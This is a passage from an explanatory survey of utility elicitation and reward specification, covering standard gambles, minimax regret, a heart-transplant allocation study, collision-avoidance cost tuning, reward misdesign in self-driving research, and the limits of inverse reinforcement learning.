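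Evidence for a stable utility also comes from outside markets. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006) measured people's utility for money from risky choices. The results contradicted one another under expected utility theory but fitted a single curve under prospect theory. That curve also agreed well with the same people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one sum to another, which involved no risk. Two such different tasks would be unlikely to agree if people were making up an answer to each.

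Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) help reconcile these findings. They allowed for people's preferences to vary from one occasion to the next and found that circular choices still weren't the main cause of reversals. Answers were quite regular within choice tasks and within pricing tasks, but people seemed to think differently in the two kinds of task. A utility curve based on one type of question may therefore predict further answers of that type quite well but predict answers to another type poorly. This is a reason to ask questions that resemble the decision the planner will have to make.

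Practice is also hard to arrange for the decisions where utilities matter most, since a patient decides about a dangerous operation only once. Wakker and Deneffe recommend cross-checks instead, such as repeating part of the series with different fixed lifespans and showing the patient any conflict between the answers. On Plott's view, resolving the conflict brings the patient closer to a utility they already had. Slovic's view implies that the patient is forming a utility during the interview and might have formed a different one with another interviewer.

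## How can a system decide without knowing the whole utility function?

A standard gamble takes several questions to measure the utility of a single outcome. This is manageable for a patient deciding about one operation, but many decisions have far more outcomes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes a car rental problem with 26 attributes, each with two to nine possible values, which gives about 61 billion combinations. A customer who answered just one question about each combination, at one question a minute, would need more than 100,000 years.

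Medical decisions have fewer outcomes, but still too many to elicit every utility from each patient. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing with 108 outcomes, such as a normal test result followed by a healthy baby, or a miscarriage caused by the test and no later pregnancy. An analyst can elicit the model's probabilities once and use them for every patient, but each patient has her own utilities. Doctors often avoided eliciting these by using one utility function for everybody, and so recommended testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

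To decide without asking too many questions, a system needs to assume more about the form of the utility function than that more of each good thing is better. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that, with only that assumption, finding the best outcome for two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In their proof, each person approves of an outcome only if it does well on certain sets of half the objectives. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 such sets, and approving of one implies nothing about the others. The system may therefore have to ask about a large share of them to find one that both people approve of.

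### Adding up attributes

The simplest assumption is that each attribute contributes its own amount of utility, whatever the values of the others. An additive utility function has the form

u(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ · vᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i, vᵢ scores that value from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and λᵢ is the attribute's weight.

An interviewer can find vᵢ with gambles about one attribute: "If everything else about the car stays the same, would you rather have a medium-sized boot for certain, or an 80% chance of a large one and a 20% chance of a small one?" This is a big advantage because, as Braziunas and Boutilier point out, people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at a time. Finding the weights requires questions about whole cars, but each car differs from a reference car in only one attribute. The rental problem then needs about 200 numbers at most.

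An additive utility function is valid only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same chances. Suppose one lottery gives a traveller a 50% chance of both a flight and a hotel room, and otherwise neither. Another gives a 50% chance of the flight alone, and otherwise the room alone. Both offer a 50% chance of the flight and a 50% chance of the room, so an additive function rates them equally. But a traveller who can't use the flight or the room alone will prefer the first lottery.

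### Attributes that interact

Generalized additive utility allows for such cases by adding up groups of attributes, which may overlap. Write a for the flight, b for the hotel and c for a hire car. The flight and the hotel belong together, and so do the hotel and the car, because a car matters more if the hotel is out of town. The utility function is then

u(a, b, c) = u₁(a, b) + u₂(b, c)

This form assumes that the traveller is indifferent between two lotteries if each flight-hotel pair has the same probability in both, and so does each hotel-car pair.

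The overlap makes the questions harder to ask. An analyst could add 0.1 to u₁ for every out-of-town hotel and subtract 0.1 from u₂, and the total would not change. So "How good is this flight with this hotel?" has no definite answer until the interviewer says which car comes with them. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding the neighbouring attributes at reference values, here a⁰ and c⁰. If the reference trip has a utility of 0, then

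u(a, b, c) = u(a, b, c⁰) + u(a⁰, b, c) − u(a⁰, b, c⁰)

The last term removes the value of the hotel itself, which the first two terms both include.

For the rental cars, Braziunas and Boutilier use 13 groups of at most five attributes, which reduces 61 billion utilities to 378 numbers. Only 26 of the questions needed to find those numbers, two per group, have to be about whole cars. Someone still has to decide which attributes interact, which they take as given. A customer won't answer 378 questions, but the system needs only enough information to pick a good car.

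### Asking the most valuable question

Chajewska and colleagues treat a patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, just like her test results. The distribution starts from the utilities of earlier patients, and the system repeats four steps:

1. Find the best plan for the current average utilities.
2. Estimate how much utility the patient would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one that is best for her.
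3. If the expected loss is small enough, recommend the plan and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

Each question is one step of a standard gamble: "Would you rather have outcome o for certain, or a chance s of the best outcome and otherwise the worst?" The answer shows only whether the utility of o is above or below s. The next question can be about a different outcome, so the system doesn't have to find the exact point of indifference. The value of a question is

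P(yes) · EU(best plan after yes) + P(no) · EU(best plan after no) − EU(best plan now)

The chance s could be any number between 0 and 1, but the system needs to check only a few. The expected utility of any plan is a straight line when plotted against the utility of o, and Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable s is always where two of these lines cross. In the last section's example, an operation cured 80% of arthritis patients and killed the rest. The two plans are equally good if arthritis has a utility of 0.80, so the system should ask whether it is above or below 0.80. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.90 or 0.97.

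Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women and simulated interviews with the rest. With a loose stopping rule, the system needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With a stricter rule, the average was 5.9 to 9.0, and the longest interview took 16 questions.

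| Stopping rule | Average questions | Average utility lost | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Strict | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The questions were also fairly easy, since s was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference. But the simulated women never made a mistake, and a real patient's answers would have the biases of any standard gamble. The loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. After only two or three questions, much of the recommendation is still based on the earlier patients, so a woman with unusual wishes is the most likely to get bad advice.

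### When no single question helps

The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. The first six form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring (each worth about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (each worth about 0.05), but the system doesn't know which pair the user likes. It can gamble on any neighbouring pair, with an equal chance of each outcome, or take the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75, for certain.

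If the system asks whether the user likes outcome 6 and the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible. Gambling on one of them is worth 0.95 if it is the right pair and 0.50 if it is not, or 0.725 on average, which is still less than the safe outcome's 0.75. If the answer is no, four pairs remain and the best gamble is worth only 0.50. The system would choose the safe outcome either way, so the question appears worthless, as does every other first question. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore asks nothing. But two or three questions would always identify the right pair and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95. They would be well worth asking, since Boutilier subtracted only 0.02 per question.

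Boutilier treats the interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are the questions and the final decisions, and each question has a cost. The observations are the user's answers, which are sometimes wrong (3% of the time in the experiments). Solving the POMDP gives a plan for the whole interview, which can include a question whose only benefit is to make a later one useful.

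These POMDPs are hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and infinitely many gambles to ask about. Boutilier's program approximated the value of each question, which took about three hours of advance computation for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. It could then choose each question within hundredths of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too rough.

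Both approaches also average over possible utility functions, which assumes that 0.1 on one is worth as much as 0.1 on another. Boutilier mentions this problem and suggests avoiding it by treating the numbers as money.

### Minimax regret

A system may not have data on earlier users from which to estimate a distribution. It can then keep a set of utility functions that fit the user's answers, without saying which are more likely. The regret of choosing x is how much better the best option would have been. The maximum regret is the largest value this can take for any utility function u still in the set:

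MR(x) = max_u [ max_x′ u(x′) − u(x) ]

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Leonard Savage described the rule in the 1950s, though he did not endorse it.

Suppose a customer is choosing between three cars, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed and safety. The weight on speed is w, the weight on safety is 1 − w, and the system knows only that w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

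| Car | Speed | Safety | Utility | At w = 0.2 | At w = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8w | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Car B has the smallest maximum regret. Its worst case is a customer with w = 0.8, who would get 0.84 from car A, 0.24 more than from car B.

If a maximum regret of 0.24 is too high, the system can ask, "Would you prefer A or B?" The two are equally good at w = 0.5. If the customer prefers A, w is above 0.5 and A is the best of the three cars, so the maximum regret falls to 0. If the customer prefers B, w is between 0.2 and 0.5. In that range, B's maximum regret is 0.14, at w = 0.2, and C's is 0.10, at w = 0.5, so the system should recommend C even though the customer has just chosen B over A. If a regret of 0.10 is still too high, the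 answer to "B or C?" will identify the best car.

Asking "A or C?" first would have been slightly better. Those cars are equally good at w = 0.4375, and the maximum regret afterwards is 0.05 whichever the customer prefers. Finding the best question means working out the regret after every possible answer, which takes too long in large problems, so Braziunas and Boutilier use a shortcut. Their program compares the recommended option with the rival that causes its maximum regret, finds the number that contributes most to the gap between them, and asks whether that number is above or below the middle of its range. In this example the rival is A, the number is w and the middle is 0.5, so the question is "A or B?"

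In a test on the rental cars with 20 simulated customers, the maximum regret dropped from 0.30 to 0.05 within 40 questions, and the program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer. Questions about small groups of attributes produced most of the reduction, but only strategies that also asked about whole cars reduced the regret to zero. People find it easier to compare two options than to judge a gamble, and such comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions, but a strategy that used only comparisons did worse after that.

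The main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each utility function is. If the system had good reason to think w was near 0.7, car A would be worth about 0.76 and B only 0.60, but the rule would still recommend B. The recommendation can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Without car C, A and B would tie, with a maximum regret of 0.24 each. Adding C raises A's to 0.38 and makes B the only recommendation. However, the rule does guarantee a limit on the loss if the customer's answers are correct and the utility function has the assumed form, whereas a Bayesian system keeps the loss small only on average, and only if its distribution is right.

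*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the rule to plans with many steps and an uncertain reward function. It treats the problem as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function that maximizes the policy's regret. This can save questions, as the office robot from the first section shows. Suppose its designer knows only that delivering coffee is worth r per step, with r between 2 and 4. With two actions left, the mail is worth 1 and the coffee 0.3r, so the maximum regret is 0.2 for the mail and 0.4 for the coffee. With three left, the mail is worth 2 and the coffee 0.81r, so the maximum regret is 1.24 for the mail and 0.38 for the coffee. The robot should choose the mail in the first case and the coffee in the second, as it did when r was known to be 3.

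### Preferences for a heart transplant policy

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. For adult hearts, the current policy sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then by waiting time. US officials are considering a points system like the one used for lungs. The designers of the lung system asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should count for more.

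Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible may say that the sickest patient should come first. But a very sick patient may not live long after the operation, and only a simulation can show what the rule does to the whole waiting list. They therefore asked people to compare the results of two hypothetical policies for the whole country, and left it to an optimizer to find a policy that produces good results. They used six measures:

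- average years of life gained per donor heart
- share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities
- transplant rate among patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- average distance that a heart travels

In one question, option B led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 95 fewer patients a year got a transplant within a year of joining the list. Patients from disadvantaged communities also got 55 fewer transplants a year under option B. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". The system treated their utility as a weighted sum of the six measures, each rescaled by its range, and had to find the weights.

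The algorithm has two phases. The first keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds a point near the middle of them. It then constructs two outcomes that would be equally good at that point and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. The participant chooses between them, and the algorithm discards the weights that would favor the other outcome. This narrows the possibilities quickly but may stall before the weights are precise enough, so the first phase ends after 30 questions.

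The second phase starts with a list of millions of candidate weights and removes those that the first phase ruled out. The algorithm pairs each remaining candidate with the outcome that someone with those weights would like best. It then draws a small random sample of these outcomes, and the participant ranks them by comparing two at a time. The algorithm discards every candidate that the ranking rules out, and repeats the process until few enough are left to compare directly. If the participant makes no mistakes, the process is certain to end within the chosen distance of the true weights, and the expected number of questions is bounded.

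In simulations, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a version of minimax regret. A recent method by Ge and colleagues needed about as few. Zilberstein and colleagues also simulated errors in the answers by shifting the difference in utility between two options by a random amount before each answer. With these errors, the combined algorithm's weights were 30% closer to the true weights than those from Ge's method. But when the shifts were as large as 0.1, the error in the combined algorithm's weights still approached 0.35, seven times the intended 0.05.

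### What the participants wanted

The survey went to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, of whom 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded another 22 people, who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. Some of them may have been bored. Others may have been unable to rank the options, which would violate the completeness condition behind the utility function. The results therefore describe people who were willing and able to make these trade-offs, rather than transplant patients or the public.

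The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for getting a transplant within a year, 0.09 and 0.10 for the two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 for distance. Participants disagreed a good deal. For example, the standard deviation of the weight on waiting-list survival was 0.20.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a neural network to allocate hearts to maximize the average participant's utility. They trained it on US records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of April to December. They simulated three other methods for comparison: the current policy; a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years; and an ideal allocation by a program that knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive.

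| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimized policy | Ideal with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survive a year on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
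| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the ideal utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

### How much the ratios depend on the assumptions

The ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which is a free choice, so they don't establish that the current policy achieves two-thirds of what is possible and the optimized one nearly all of it. Zilberstein and colleagues measured waiting-list survival on a scale from 50% to 100%. If they had started the scale at 0%, with every trade-off and every participant's answers unchanged, each policy's utility would be 0.28 higher. The ratio would then be 0.79 for the current policy and 0.97 for the optimized one.

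A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the current policy and the ideal one each alternative closes, because this doesn't depend on the choice of zero point. The optimized policy closes 84% of the gap and the greedy rule 77%. The greedy rule uses none of the participants' answers, so most of the improvement over the current policy doesn't require eliciting any utilities. The elicited weights mainly improve access for the two disadvantaged groups, while reducing the years of life gained per heart by about a tenth of a year.

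Both policies were also scored with the utility function that the optimizer was set to maximize, but experts designed the current tiers without a utility function.

The optimized policy does better than the current one on every measure except distance, so almost anyone who cares about the other five measures should prefer it, whatever their exact weights.

The size of the gain is less certain. About nine-tenths of it comes from years of life gained, which Zilberstein and colleagues predicted using survival models they fitted to past transplants. The greedy and optimized policies choose patients using the same predictions, so they will tend to pick patients whose benefit the models overestimate. This probably inflates both policies' scores.

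A weighted sum also assumes that trade-offs are constant. It treats a rise in survival from 50% to 60% as being as valuable as one from 90% to 100%, and it can't represent someone who cares about fairness only once survival is high enough. To check the assumption, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more random questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the questions that participants called too close. When errors were excused if the predicted difference was 0.1 or less, the figure rose to 91.2%. The remaining 9% of answers contradict the weights by more than the largest error in the simulations, so either people are noisier than the simulated participants or their utilities are not weighted sums. Asking some questions twice would have helped distinguish these explanations.

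Averaging the participants' weights is the same as maximizing the sum of their utilities, which requires putting everyone on a common scale. Zilberstein and colleagues did this by scaling each participant's weights to form a vector of the same length. They could instead have made each person's weights add up to 1, and the participants' answers don't show which method is right. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six measures. Years of life get 58% of the combined weight if each person's weights add up to 1, but 41% if the vectors have equal length.

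Many of the questions were unnecessary for choosing between these four policies. Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight, but it differs by only 0.3 percentage points across the policies, so its exact weight hardly affects which policy is best. A system using minimax regret would have had little reason to ask about it. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would still be useful when the available policies change, which takes more questions than making a single decision does.

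### Elicitation by conversation

All these methods start from a list of attributes that a designer has chosen. If a customer cares about something that isn't on the list, no sequence of comparisons will reveal it. A language model can instead ask open questions and work with whatever the customer mentions.

An early test was *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), who called their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviewed people about topics such as which articles they wanted to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. It asked open or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge, and then predicted their answers to new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. People also said the interviews took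 less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

GATE produces a transcript, however, not a utility function. A planner weighing a 6% risk against a cost can't get the weights from a remark such as "safety matters a lot to me", just as it can't get a probability from the word "improbable". Later work therefore combines conversation with formal methods. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as stand-ins for people, to reduce the number of questions people have to answer.

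The heart transplant study directly compares the two kinds of evidence. Participants could explain each choice in their own words, and 13 of the 26 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues had three language models predict the ten further answers from these participants' answers and explanations. In a second version, the models also received the fitted weights and the prediction based on them. A third version used the weights alone when they clearly favoured one option, and used the language model only for close cases.

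| Language model | Answers and explanations | With the fitted weights as well | Language model for close cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The fitted weights alone predicted 82.3% of the answers, more than any of the nine combinations, though they beat the best combination by only four answers out of 130. The language models alone did clearly worse, even though they received every comparison the algorithm used to fit the weights. GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral 7B are small models, and a stronger one might make better use of the explanations.

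The test also put conversation at a disadvantage. The participants wrote comments on questions that the algorithm had chosen, and no language model could ask them what they meant. Every further question used the same six measures, so an explanation that mentioned a seventh, such as the patient's age, could not improve the predictions much. Open questions are probably more useful earlier, when a designer is deciding what to measure. The designer can then get the weights from comparisons.

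An interviewer that raises new considerations may also change what the person wants. If Slovic is right that people construct their preferences while answering, a language model that mentions fairness before survival could elicit different weights from one that mentions survival first. An analyst could check for this by eliciting weights from the same person in two differently worded interviews and comparing the resulting plans.

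## Can rewards be written by hand or inferred from behaviour?

For most planners that act over many steps, either a designer writes the reward function and adjusts it until the planner behaves well, or a program infers it from records of what people did or which of two results they preferred. Neither method requires an interview with difficult questions about gambles. But a designer's numbers can imply trade-offs that hardly anyone would accept, and many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

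### Tuning the costs of a collision alert

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and one new version with only a few changes took nearly six years. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a replacement, ACAS X, which models each encounter as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million states. Its designers assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing an alert, reversing its direction or demanding a faster climb or descent. A computer then takes about ten minutes to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state.

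The costs are settings that the engineers adjust, not measurements of anybody's utility. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* how the project chose them over fifteen months. The engineers ran each version through millions of simulated encounters, based on nine months of US radar data, and through more than 100,000 real encounters recorded near busy airports. They compared it with TCAS on safety, disruption to normal traffic, and whether pilots would find the alerts acceptable, then changed the costs and repeated the tests.

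The first three versions of ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which are the most disruptive kind of alert. So the engineers raised the penalty for every alert and added a new penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one required by the alert. By the ninth version, ACAS X gave 28% fewer instructions to climb or descend than TCAS. The risk of a near collision was 1.48% of the risk without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS.

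This worked because the engineers could recognise good results and had an existing system to beat. They didn't need to know how many needless alerts are as bad as one near collision. But the costs suit the traffic they were tuned on, so the project made a separate table for aircraft approaching parallel runways, which fly close together on purpose. Slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describe a later version in which a computer searches for good costs and pauses from time to time so that analysts can revise the objective. The analysts' preferences about results therefore still determine the costs, much as the participants' preferences did in the heart transplant study.

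### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

Designers without such a benchmark can make serious mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The review examines ten of the papers in detail, and nine of those give enough information to calculate the total reward for a whole trip.

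The simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. The crashed trip earns a higher total reward under seven of the nine reward functions.

A second test finds the risk of crashing that a reward function accepts. Write G for the total reward of a trip and p for the chance of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

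p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

This is a standard gamble in reverse. The utilities are already on paper, and the analyst solves for the probability. If a successful trip covers a distance d and a crash happens halfway, the average distance between crashes at that point is

[p / (1 − p) + 0.5] · d

Suppose a designer gives 100 points to a successful 10 km trip, 0 to staying parked and −900 to a trip that ends in a crash. Driving then has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever the chance of a successful trip exceeds 0.9, so the program should drive even if it crashes about once every 95 km. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10 million points.

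Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, where crashing matters less, but only an enormous error could close a gap that large.

The penalties are low because a program that has just started to learn crashes constantly and, if penalised as heavily as it should be, may learn never to move. Researchers behind eight of the ten papers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the numbers until the program drove acceptably. Their penalties therefore depend partly on what helped a particular program learn. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting the training with a smaller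 one and raising it as the driving improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded ways of driving that usually lead to good results, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These rewards can make the driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian, and the developers of the racing program noticed that it missed the best line through the track because it always steered towards the middle. A reward function that ignores passengers' comfort is also flawed, because it doesn't penalise violent braking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the complaint that self-driving car researchers give too little attention to designing rewards.

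### Hints that change nothing

There is a safe way to give hints. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a designer can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from state s to state s′ without changing which policy is best. Φ can be any function of the state, and researchers call it a potential.

Suppose the office robot has a discount factor γ of 0.9, and the designer sets Φ to 10 in the lab and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gets an extra 9 for entering the lab, loses 1 for each step it stays there, and loses 10 when it leaves. If it enters, stays for one step and leaves, the discounted extra rewards add up to 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. Over a whole plan, the extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Ng, Harada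 and Russell also showed that the only other change that preserves the best plan in every environment is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

This result helps designers, but it makes it harder to infer a robot's rewards from its behaviour. A robot with the extra rewards gains reward for entering the lab and loses it for leaving, yet it behaves exactly like a robot without them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

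Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed person acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make that person's policy optimal.

Write P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the person's policy, P_a for the table if the person took some other action a instead, and R for the list of rewards in each state. The policy is optimal if, for every action a,

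(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The condition means that switching to another action for one step never leads to better states on average.

A reward that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, meets this condition for every policy, because no action then leads to more reward than any other. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that favours rewards under which the person would lose a lot by switching to another action. The rule selects an informative reward, but we can't tell from the behaviour whether it is the true one.

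Later methods add other assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) penalises reward functions under which actions nobody took would be optimal, then picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. A program that used this method on hospital porters observed before a new lift opened could wrongly conclude that they disliked the lift. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows people's rewards to change over time, but assumes that the changes are few or that the rewards depend on a small set of shared features.

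The most common assumption is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses a with probability

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If three actions have Q values of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An observer can recover the differences between the values from these frequencies. Someone who never made mistakes would take the first action every time, and the observer would learn nothing about the other two.

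The mistakes therefore carry information, and they rule out a reward of zero unless the person acts completely at random. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a related model that potentials remain undetectable even with unlimited data.

Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether a person values success or the attempt itself. Suppose a delivery succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for each success and a reward of 5 for each attempt lead to the same behaviour. If a better robot succeeds 90% of the time, an attempt is worth 9 under the first reward function but still 5 under the second. If the robot could instead do another job worth 7, it should make the delivery under the first function and do the other job under the second. The ambiguity matters only when someone uses the reward in a new setting, which is often the reason for learning it. Watching the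 person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

No simple formula describes how people act. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how wrong the formula can be before the inferred rewards become unreliable. An error in β does no harm, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. But even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

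For example, suppose a program assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.90, when it is really 0.91. Adding a potential of 1,000 for the lab to any reward function the program finds would fit the behaviour just as well. At 0.90, entering the lab, staying for one step and leaving adds 900 − 90 − 810 = 0 to the total discounted reward. But if a robot plans with the correct factor of 0.91, the same visit adds 900 − 91 − 828.1 = −19.1, so the robot may avoid the lab for no reason.

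Small errors in recording the person's choices can be as damaging. If two actions differ in value by only 0.02 and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the better one 50.5% of the time. An observer who measures 49.5% will conclude that the person prefers the worse one.

These theorems describe the worst case. A program designed to favour small rewards wouldn't choose a potential of 1,000, and someone who is nearly indifferent between two actions loses little if a planner picks the wrong one. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the failures, as long as the true one is still among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments from 2021 in which false models of behaviour caused large errors, but more accurate models caused smaller ones. Better psychological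 models should therefore help. For example, most programs assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but plenty of evidence contradicts both assumptions.

### Good at winning or bad at losing

An observer also has to assume something about how competent the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns rewards into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

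For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the opposite planner the opposite rewards then produces

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

which is the original policy. So a rational person with reward R acts exactly like an anti-rational person with reward −R. A chess champion might want to win and be very good at it, or want to lose and be very bad at it.

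More observation can't settle the matter, because the two people would act alike in every environment. Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. The anti-rational champion takes hardly any more words to describe than the rational one, and some absurd explanations are simpler than both. One says that the person wants nothing and follows the observed policy blindly, and another says that the person wants only to do whatever they are doing at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. That length depends on the programming language, so their argument covers only languages that they consider reasonable.

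Nobody thinks that chess champions are trying to lose, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this confidence comes from assumptions people share about one another, which a program won't have unless somebody supplies them. It's easy to tell the program that people are not anti-rational, but much harder to tell it which of their ordinary choices are mistakes. Correcting the arthritis patient's utility from 0.90 to 0.71, for example, meant attributing the original answer to the patient's planner rather than the reward.

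### Learning from comparisons

People who can't demonstrate a task can often still say which of two attempts they prefer. The usual way to turn such answers into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that somebody prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people choose A over B 73% of the time, r(A) is higher than r(B) by about 1. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, which an analyst can check. A program fits the model by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers of language models use the same method to train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers.

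The rewards from this model may not work as utilities, because their scale comes from how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. Almost everyone prefers $11 to $10, so the model puts a very large gap between them. If 60% of patients prefer one of two treatments, the model puts a gap of only 0.4 between the treatments, even if each patient would be devastated to get the wrong one. A planner that multiplied these rewards by probabilities would give up a patient's preferred treatment for a dollar. The rewards are better suited to ranking options than to weighing risks, unless somebody has checked them against choices between gambles.

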